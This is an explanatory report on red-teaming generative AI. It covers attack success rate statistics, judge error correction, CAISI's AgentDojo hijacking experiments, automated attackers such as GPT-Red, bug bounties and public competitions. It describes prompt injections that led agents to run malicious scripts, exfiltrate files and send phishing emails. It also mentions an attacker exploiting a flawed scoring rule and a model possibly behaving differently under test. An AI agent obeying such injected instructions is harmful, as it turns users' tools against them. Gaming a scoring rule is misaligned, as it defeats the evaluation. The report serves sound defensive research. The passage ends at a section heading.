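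The number of possible inputs does not by itself show that automated tests fall short, because automated testing can be useful in a huge input space when faults are easy to recognise. Generative AI is difficult to test because it combines a huge input space with no reliable oracle (a mechanism for deciding whether an output is acceptable). A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does not crash, and the advice may be well written, so an automated test may miss the fault.

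Fuzzing should work much better where an AI failure is as easy to recognise as a crash, such as when an agent sends customer data to an unapproved address. Huo and colleagues describe early fuzzers for the tools that agents use, including sequences of several tools, but say no comprehensive framework yet exists for handling the variation in agents' behaviour.

Dijkstra's answer to the multiplier problem was to reason from the machine's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Engineers cannot yet do this nearly as confidently for a large language model, but they can sometimes reduce the number of inputs. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, checking every input in a finite set can prove that a function is correct. A bank could let customers choose from 40 fixed questions, make the model's outputs repeatable and check all 40 answers. The bank would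 lose much of the benefit of a chatbot, but that might be a sensible trade for a high-risk function.

Human testers cover even less of the input space than programs do, so coverage alone can't justify using them. The better argument is that people choose more promising attacks. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding the worst inputs, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) made the same claim. Both cite the same 2024 study, so they amount to one piece of evidence, which is old for such a fast-moving field.

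Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal faults in a program but can never prove that it has none. This applies to red teams as much as to benchmarks. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but if a team finds nothing, the company learns only that those testers did not succeed with the access and time they had. A security leader should not accept a clean red-team report as proof of safety, just as they should not accept a clean benchmark result as proof.

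### Automated red teaming

Programs can also adapt, so the weakness of fixed tests is not by itself a reason to prefer human testers. *Jailbreak-Zero* describes a method in which one language model generates attacks on another, looking for any behaviour that a written policy forbids, rather than testing with a fixed set of unsafe examples. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* also has its system create new tests during each run, within a fixed limit on queries, and measures how much the resulting attacks differ from known ones.

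Large developers already use such systems. *AutoPI* reports that Google DeepMind rewards its automated red teamer for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not just new wordings. OpenAI requires its system not to settle into a single style of attack. These measures address a weakness of automation, since a program that has found one successful trick may otherwise keep varying it.

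The large number of possible inputs, the variation in outputs and the ability of attackers to adapt are therefore reasons for adaptive testing at scale, which may be largely automatic. The main reasons to involve people are the oracle problem and the importance of context. Someone has to decide which outcomes would matter in a particular bank or hospital, write the policy and settle disputed results, but that person need not be the one who attacks the system. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming*, for example, a program searches for vulnerabilities, and human experts audit a sample of its findings to estimate how many are false alarms.

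## What an attack success rate can and cannot tell

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successes. The rate depends not only on the model but also on what the testers tried to obtain, how many tries they allowed and who decided what counted as a success. Two competent teams could therefore report very different rates for the same model, and a buyer who sees "12%" in a vendor's report may mistake it for a property of the model alone.

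### The definition

Suppose testers have a list of n goals. In a jailbreak test, a goal is usually a harmful request, such as one for help with a phishing website. For each goal P, the testers make an attack and receive a response R. The judge may be a person, a language model or a simple program that searches for phrases of refusal. It gives J(R, P) = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With one response per goal, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores:

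ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

Many testers instead make several attempts at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. They also call this an attack success rate, although it is a share of goals rather than attempts. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and succeed exactly once on 40 of them and never on the rest, they succeed in 4% of attempts and achieve 40% of goals.

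Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. All of them work for Microsoft, which has also made much of the case for red teaming. They treat a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that testers can't say which probability they mean without a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what means, under what conditions and to what end.

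- The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The judge only approximates them.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers might ask for and how often. The testers' list is meant to be a sample from it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's access, information, resources and constraints.

For the bank's chatbot, success could mean getting it to reveal any part of another customer's statement. The goals could be to get the account details a fraudster would want, and the conditions could be an ordinary customer login and 50 messages. A second team that also had the chatbot's confidential instructions would be estimating a different probability, so the two teams' rates could differ and both be correct.

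A precise definition of an unsafe response can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine testers who count a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The testers would learn nothing about safety from the results, even if they measured this perfectly.

### Two requirements for a comparison

Suppose a new jailbreak method has a success rate of 0.65 and an older one 0.40. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe only the patients in the trial, so doctors have to generalise to other patients before they can call the new treatment superior, and that requires at least a test of statistical significance. They also have to decide whether three-year survival is what they mean by "superior", since treatments differ in side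 effects and cost. The comparison would also be invalid if it set two-year survival on the new treatment against three-year survival on the standard one.

That last mistake violates their first requirement, conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Their other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the probability it is supposed to estimate. They consider the two together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. In their earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), they took the stricter position that these rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later position is more useful to buyers, who have to choose between products.

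### How the number of tries changes the rate

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50, even though the system is equally vulnerable on every attempt.

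Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the comparison was uneven, because Huang's method had 392 responses per goal in which to find a success, while the rival had one. Even a 1% chance of success per response would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending the same 100 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 chat models. They collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 randomness settings. On the larger model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose markedly as the output became more random. More randomness made success less likely for many requests, but it gave others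 that had almost no chance of success a small one, which made them more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the baseline test from a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreak methods. Chu and colleagues allowed each method about 50 tries per request but gave the unmodified requests only one, and reported a baseline success rate of 0.31 for the smaller Llama 2 chat model. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times at a highly random setting, the rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 0.88 on that model, and most were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but a jailbreak's reported advantage may come largely from the extra tries. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has also measured the effect of repeated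 attempts in attacks on agents.

Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking of attack methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two methods on Vicuna, a small open model. Under the original rules, the first method had a success rate of 64% and the second 32%. When they limited both to five responses per goal, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. They had also changed how the first method searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

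The formula can mislead when some goals are easier than others. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every goal has a 2% chance per try, in which case about 64% of them will be achieved within 50 tries. It could also mean that 2 goals in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the rate after 50 tries is still 2%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how the chances vary between goals. From 100 tries per goal, its method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each goal's observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, partly because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance per try will usually have no successes in 100 tries,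 but will almost always have at least one in 1,000.

Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A company worried about attackers who keep trying should therefore ask for the success rate after different numbers of tries.

Variants of the same attack raise a similar problem. Suppose three variants each achieve a different 20% of the goals, with no overlap. The best single rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all three achieves 60%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting this combined figure, along with how far the best variant's rate exceeds the average.

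### Goals that are not harmful

An attack success rate can lack measurement validity because the test requests are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that Chu and colleagues had used to test compliance with OpenAI's ban on certain political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not break it for two, while the other seven were borderline. Several requests were only questions about whether the model *could* help with a campaign, without specifying one. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the model breaks the policy.

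This also makes it risky to compare rates between kinds of harm. If attacks on a model succeed 80% of the time with political requests and 30% with violent ones, the model may be weaker on politics, or the political requests may have been easier to answer without doing harm.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success or flag a failure as a success. The expected rate is therefore

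reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. Suppose attacks on a chatbot truly succeed 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the expected counts are:

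| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as successes | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reported rate is about 5.9%, nearly six times the true one, and only about 15% of the flagged attempts are real successes. This happens even though the judge seems fairly accurate, because failures are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the successes. When successes are common, the reported rate is too low instead. If the true rate were 90%, the same judge would report 81.5%.

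Testers who know the judge's error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (reported rate − share of failures flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures flagged)

Here that is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), which gives back 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and including that sample's uncertainty in the final margin of error. The correction is sensitive to small errors in these estimates when successes are rare. If the testers had estimated the false-alarm rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected success rate would be slightly below zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the method also fails if the judge is as likely to flag a failure as a success.

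Two systems' attack success rates may not be comparable even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two. They also cite published results in which the choice of judge changed which of two Claude models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

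Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap when they tried eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while a language model applying written criteria gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Many answers just translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

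Better judges also struggle with responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. People had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals. Refusals are probably easier to judge, so these judges may do better on ordinary output. A vendor's claim that its judge agrees closely with humans therefore needs checking on responses to attacks.

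False alarms accumulate over repeated tries just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge's errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as achieved after 50 tries each. With the 5% rate in the example above, the figure would be about 92%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on a very large number of tries looked the most effective before the researchers corrected for false alarms and came last afterward.

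### Ranking models and claiming improvement

A ranking of models deserves some trust if the testers used the same goals, access and number of tries for every model and checked the judge's errors separately for each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance for each system and attack method. Few jailbreak studies do this, and without detailed records, testers often can't fix a comparison later. Rates from public competitions are harder to compare because entrants choose their own attacks.

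Testing two models with the same attacks may still be unfair. If the testers developed the attacks on one of the models, that model may look worse only because the attacks suit it. A buyer should ask which model the testers used to develop the attacks.

The same problems affect a developer's claim that a repair worked. If the developer in the example above halves the true success rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from about 5.9% to 5.4%, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise. If the repair instead prevents no attacks but makes the model's refusals easier to recognise, so that the judge wrongly flags 3% of failures rather than 5%, the reported rate falls to about 3.9%, a much larger drop than the real improvement produced. A developer could also make a repair look effective by allowing 50 tries before it and 10 afterwards. If the chance of success stayed at 2% per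 try, the rate would still fall from 64% to 18%.

A small test can miss a real fall in the attack success rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in a widely used benchmark, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Both figures assume that the judge classifies every response correctly.

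### Reading a report of zero successes

If a team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 attempts would produce no successes only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is about 0.049). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A bank whose chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month could see no failures in a test of this size and still have as many as 1,000 a month in use.

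The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those tested. If the 300 prompts were all in English, it does not apply to prompts in Welsh. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other much more than they resembled the queries. This is some evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but checking that would require a collection of attack traffic.

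The attempts must also be independent. Testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. With groups of ten similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 2%. Kaur adds that an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. A red team therefore cannot calculate the bound by dividing 3 by its total number of messages.

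A skilled team's failure to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is acceptable. Kaur gives a hypothetical team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, the odds fall only to two thirds. To estimate a team's ability, a company could have it attack a system with a known fault. Few developers report such a check, and the estimate might be misleading if the real target behaves differently when it detects a test.

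### What a single success shows

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a red team that measures nothing can still provide an "existence proof" by finding a fault that nobody knew about. If a tester obtains another customer's statement from the bank's chatbot, the bank can start fixing the fault without an attack success rate, a representative sample or a comparison with another bank.

Someone needs to confirm a reported success, because about 85% of the judge's flags in the worked example were false alarms. For a leaked statement, they need to check that the data are real and belong to another customer. Confirming that advice is harmful may require an expert.

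One successful attack is much less informative about how often a fault occurs. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. A single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure is evidence for the higher rate, and stronger evidence than no failures would be for the lower. So for rare but very serious harms, one confirmed example can be more informative than a long run of refusals. A buyer choosing between two chatbots still needs comparable rates, because a determined team will probably succeed at least once against either.

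## Controlled experiments: fixed tests, adaptive attackers and automated testers

An attacker who adapts should do better than a fixed list of attacks, but to measure by how much, testers have to try both on the same system. CAISI did this with an AI agent in work it published in January 2025, and more recent studies have compared human attackers with automated ones.

### CAISI's hijacking experiment

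CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, an open-source environment for testing agents, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with tools the agent can use. In every scenario, the agent comes across a hidden prompt injection while working on a legitimate task from a user. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, which testers can check directly.

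The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. It also resisted previously tested attacks much better than the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own, those results could have misled a buyer into thinking the upgrade had largely solved the problem.

CAISI's staff then organised a red teaming exercise with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of Workspace's user tasks, then tried them on Workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

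The team held tasks back because attackers who practise on a task can develop an attack that works only on that task. The new attacks also succeeded when the team tried them in the Travel, Slack and Banking environments. CAISI concluded that real attackers may not need detailed information about the environment they are attacking.

People developed the new attacks, and CAISI did not give an automated attacker the same task. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adapting attacks to the target, but it provides little evidence about whether a person or a program should adapt them.

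CAISI also found that the benchmark left out some serious harms. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs and extending AgentDojo, adding attacks that ran a program on the user's computer, sent out the user's files in bulk, or emailed a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three kinds of attack. A buyer could not have assessed these risks from the original scenarios, even if the agent had scored perfectly on them.

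### Five tasks and 25 attempts

CAISI looked more closely at five of the attacker's tasks:

- sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- sending a personalised phishing email to each person the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest cloud files, deleting them and demanding a ransom.

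The success rate averaged 57% across the five tasks but varied widely between them. The malicious script had a high success rate and could let an attacker do much more damage afterwards. File theft succeeded less often, but a company would worry about it far more than about the harmless email. The average gives all five tasks equal weight, so a developer could lower it by stopping the harmless email while the script still worked.

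When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been within a billionth of 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed in difficulty, and some attacks probably had almost no chance of success however often CAISI repeated them. For example, the average would be 80% if attacks on four of the five tasks always succeeded at least once in 25 attempts and attacks on the fifth never did.

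Limiting the number of attempts helps most against attacks that work some of the time. It does little to prevent an attack that usually works the first time. It also does little against one that almost never works, because the attacker needs a new idea rather than more tries.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and neither 11% nor 81% shows how secure a current product is. The large gap between the two figures is more informative, and it was not unique to this model. Adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero.

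### Algorithms and human attackers

In ordinary computer security, attackers use software tools, but Nasr and colleagues write that new attacks still come mainly from human ingenuity, except in fairly simple search problems such as password cracking. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little computation were far more effective than any person at finding small changes to pictures that fooled the classifiers.

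Researchers then tried similar algorithms on language models, with disappointing results. An algorithm cannot alter a word very slightly and measure the effect, as it can with a pixel. One well-known method sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short piece of text. As late as October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed.

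Many newer automated attackers are language models. They can read the target's reply, work out why an attempt failed and try something else, much as a human tester does.

### People and programs on the same targets

In an ideal comparison, researchers would randomly assign human and automated testers to the same systems and give them equal access and budgets. None of the following comparisons meets that standard, although the two from 2026 come closer than the first.

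Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. The authors work for Dreadnode, which developed the site. They treated each user's work on each of 30 challenges as one case. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, against 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

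Users chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled or more persistent. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. The researchers classified sessions partly by volume, and their first set of rules labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual. More attempts give more chances to succeed, so the higher solve rate does not show that the programs chose better attacks.

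Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so the manual solutions include many of the easier challenges. They recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their figures only weakly support this. Users who mixed the two solved 63.1% of their cases, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. In some of the mixed cases, users may have turned to automation because they were stuck.

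In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much stronger automated attacker of the same name, which OpenAI trained from its GPT-5.5 model. GPT-Red practised against a group of defender models that were learning to resist it at the same time. It earned a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

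OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers by recreating the scenarios of a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. It removed the attacks that the competitors had written and had GPT-Red write its own. The target was GPT-5.1 in both cases, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

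Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without special training as an attacker. When it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Practice on the target therefore explains part of GPT-Red's lead over people. The practice tool could also show the target's complete run and the probabilities of its words. A scammer with only an email address would not have this information.

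The human figures came from the earlier competition, so the human and automated attackers did not work under the same limits on time or queries. Training GPT-Red also took roughly as much computing power as one of the main late stages in training OpenAI's recent commercial models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published training run for safety. A developer can spread that expense over many tests, but a bank could not justify it for one chatbot. The result for the ordinary GPT-5.5 is more relevant to the bank, which could let a general-purpose model practise on its own chatbot.

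OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, an office vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. This was only one system, but it shows the attacks can work outside a test environment.

Wallace and colleagues say their results do not mean that GPT-Red is universally better than human testers, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. In the comparison, people had already chosen the scenarios and the attacker's goals. GPT-Red also had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

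Anthropic set its automated system a harder test by comparing it with the best human entry rather than an average one. Hundreds of people have taken part in the company's bug bounty for jailbreaks. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all of them together, with only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Previous goals* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October.

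Anthropic tested an automated system on eight questions from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, the filters meant to block help with such weapons. It tried each question against three generations of the classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

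This is strong evidence for automation, particularly since it concerns harmful content, where success is hard to judge and automated testing should therefore be weakest. The saving in labour is less certain, because a bounty can stay open for months while each participant works on it for a few evenings, and Anthropic gives no figure for the computing cost. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its short announcement how it scored the submissions or whether the system had learned from earlier human ones. It plans to publish a fuller account.

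OpenAI's and Anthropic's results both contradict the view that people still find the best attacks. Both companies built the attackers they were assessing and have a stake in the results, but the margins are too large to dismiss.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) offers better evidence than the Crucible data that people and programs can complement each other. The paper describes tests of one automated system with different collections of attack methods. The system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-devised methods, 78% with only AI-proposed methods, and either 82% (according to the paper's table) or 86% (according to its text) with both. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that neither collection made the other redundant.

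### The variety of the faults

A high success rate can come from exploiting one weakness many times. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier automated methods usually achieved either variety or success, but not both. To get both, they had a language model propose many different goals, then rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from its previous ones.

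*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that training can still narrow an attacker's range. By the twelfth round of three training runs, the attacks on any given goal had lost 37% to 39% of their spread (how much they differed from one another), while the success rate remained above its starting level. The fall was smaller after the researchers adjusted for changes in attack length, and its cause is uncertain because they had no comparison group.

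*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared trained attackers with the small model they started from. On the kinds of goal used in training, the best trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, against 33.89% for the untrained model. On unfamiliar goals, the figures were 29.35% and 20.87%. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained attackers. A reward for variety sometimes helped but made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

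Repetition among attacks matters when a developer uses them to repair a model. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Sweden ran two automated tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

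The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested each version against three attacks that were not in its training data. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one failed on 11. The test was small and used tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model. Even so, training on the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

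The researchers think the explanation is at least partly that the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Both tools checked for variety by comparing wording, and one passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A security leader whose vendor has tested a product against thousands of successful attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

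Wallace and colleagues had the same problem in early trials, when attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders helped, and attacks that worked on one model did not always work on another. GPT-Red also found a kind of attack new to its developers, which another team discovered at about the same time. But the claim that its attacks are highly varied rests mainly on the researchers' own inspection. The comparisons with people measured success rates, so a human team with a lower rate might still have found weaknesses that the program missed.

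### Whether generative AI is still hard to test automatically

In the 2026 comparisons, automated attackers adapted to the target and did better than people, including the best entrants in a large bug bounty. The news site VentureBeat, in an article on two OpenAI papers about red teaming, wrote that generative models are "difficult to test through automated means alone". That was reasonable when the best automated attackers were slow and repetitive, but it no longer holds for finding attacks on a well-defined target.

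The word "alone" is still justified, because in all of these tests people chose the harm, decided what the attacker could reach and wrote the rule for success. Programs can help with some of this, as Beutel and colleagues showed by having a language model propose goals, but someone still has to decide which harms matter most.

People also need to check what the program has counted as a success, because an automated attacker may exploit a fault in the scoring rule instead of one in the target. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, the target had instructions never to use certain symbols. The checker counted any reply in Chinese as a violation, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues also had to reject attacks that altered things a real attacker could not reach. They did this with automatic checks, but people had to define the limits first.

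A company with limited staff could therefore automate most of the repeated attacks and have its human testers choose scenarios, look for kinds of harm nobody has specified, and review the attacks reported as successful.

### From experiments to real attacks

An adaptive attacker can use known attacks as well as new ones, so a fixed test tends to understate what a determined attacker could achieve. In CAISI's experiment the difference was 70 percentage points. OpenAI found a much smaller one with GPT-5.6, released in 2026. None of the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition genuinely succeeded against it, while GPT-Red, writing new attacks for the same kind of scenario, succeeded just under 4% of the time. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. Because the gap varies so much, a buyer cannot estimate the risk from adaptive attacks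 by multiplying a vendor's benchmark score by a standard factor.

These experiments also don't show how often real attackers succeed. CAISI's testers could practise freely, while a criminal might lose access after a few suspicious messages. OpenAI tested the model without the protections that surround it in the company's products, which Wallace and colleagues say inflates the success rate compared with real attacks. But a criminal group may spend more time on a valuable target than any test allows.

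The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. The bank should expect about four incidents a year from an attack that works 80% of the time if five people try it, but about 100 from one that works 0.1% of the time if 100,000 people do. In an experiment, the researchers choose the number of attempts. Public competitions, whose data CAISI has since studied, bring in many more attackers, but the organisers invite them and set the targets. To estimate its own losses, the bank would need records of attacks on its live chatbot, and those records would omit attacks that nobody noticed.

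## What public competitions have found

A public competition invites hundreds or thousands of outsiders to attack AI systems, usually for prizes. The main security reason for holding one, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, is that people competing to break current models come closer to real, adaptive attackers than a fixed test does. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event also had a political reason. Companies that test in private decide for themselves what their models should withstand, and the organisers wanted the people who will use the technology to have a say. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints their argument.

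Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs several of the largest competitions on a website called the Arena. The organisers pick the models and write scenarios, each with a simulated setting, a harmful outcome for entrants to bring about and a rule for deciding whether they succeeded. Entrants see the agent's response immediately and can revise their attack. They don't know which company's model they are attacking, which makes it harder to favour or punish a particular developer. Where possible, a program checks whether the harm occurred, and a language model judges the other cases.

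### Two early exercises

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic study in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots. The study was closer to piecework than to a contest, since most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Anthropic assigned the workers at random to models of three sizes and four types. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend.

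Prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless had reduced toxic output in Anthropic's earlier fixed tests, but it made no discernible difference when people were trying to provoke the model. CAISI's later experiment with an agent had a similar result.

The study also had problems that later organisers would face. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but three reviewers who read a sample of 1,000 showed only poor to fair agreement on which had succeeded. Because pay depended on volume, some workers produced many near-identical attacks from a template. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

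At DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight models misbehave. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, each participant had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks, and seven judges scored the entries. The tasks ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting the model to give a wrong answer to a sum. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%.

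ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. The organisers noticed that the most successful approaches looked much like ordinary use. A customer who mentions an opinion while asking a question could therefore get a false but agreeable answer without intending an attack. This supports Microsoft's practice of imitating ordinary users as well as attackers.

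The 2023 event could not rank the eight models fairly because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with additional layers of protection. AI Village, one of the organising groups, described it in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* as a search for "single examples of the model behaving poorly". For 2024 the group asked entrants to write proper reports of flaws instead. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the new focus on process and rigour a step in the right direction.

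### The 2025 agent competition

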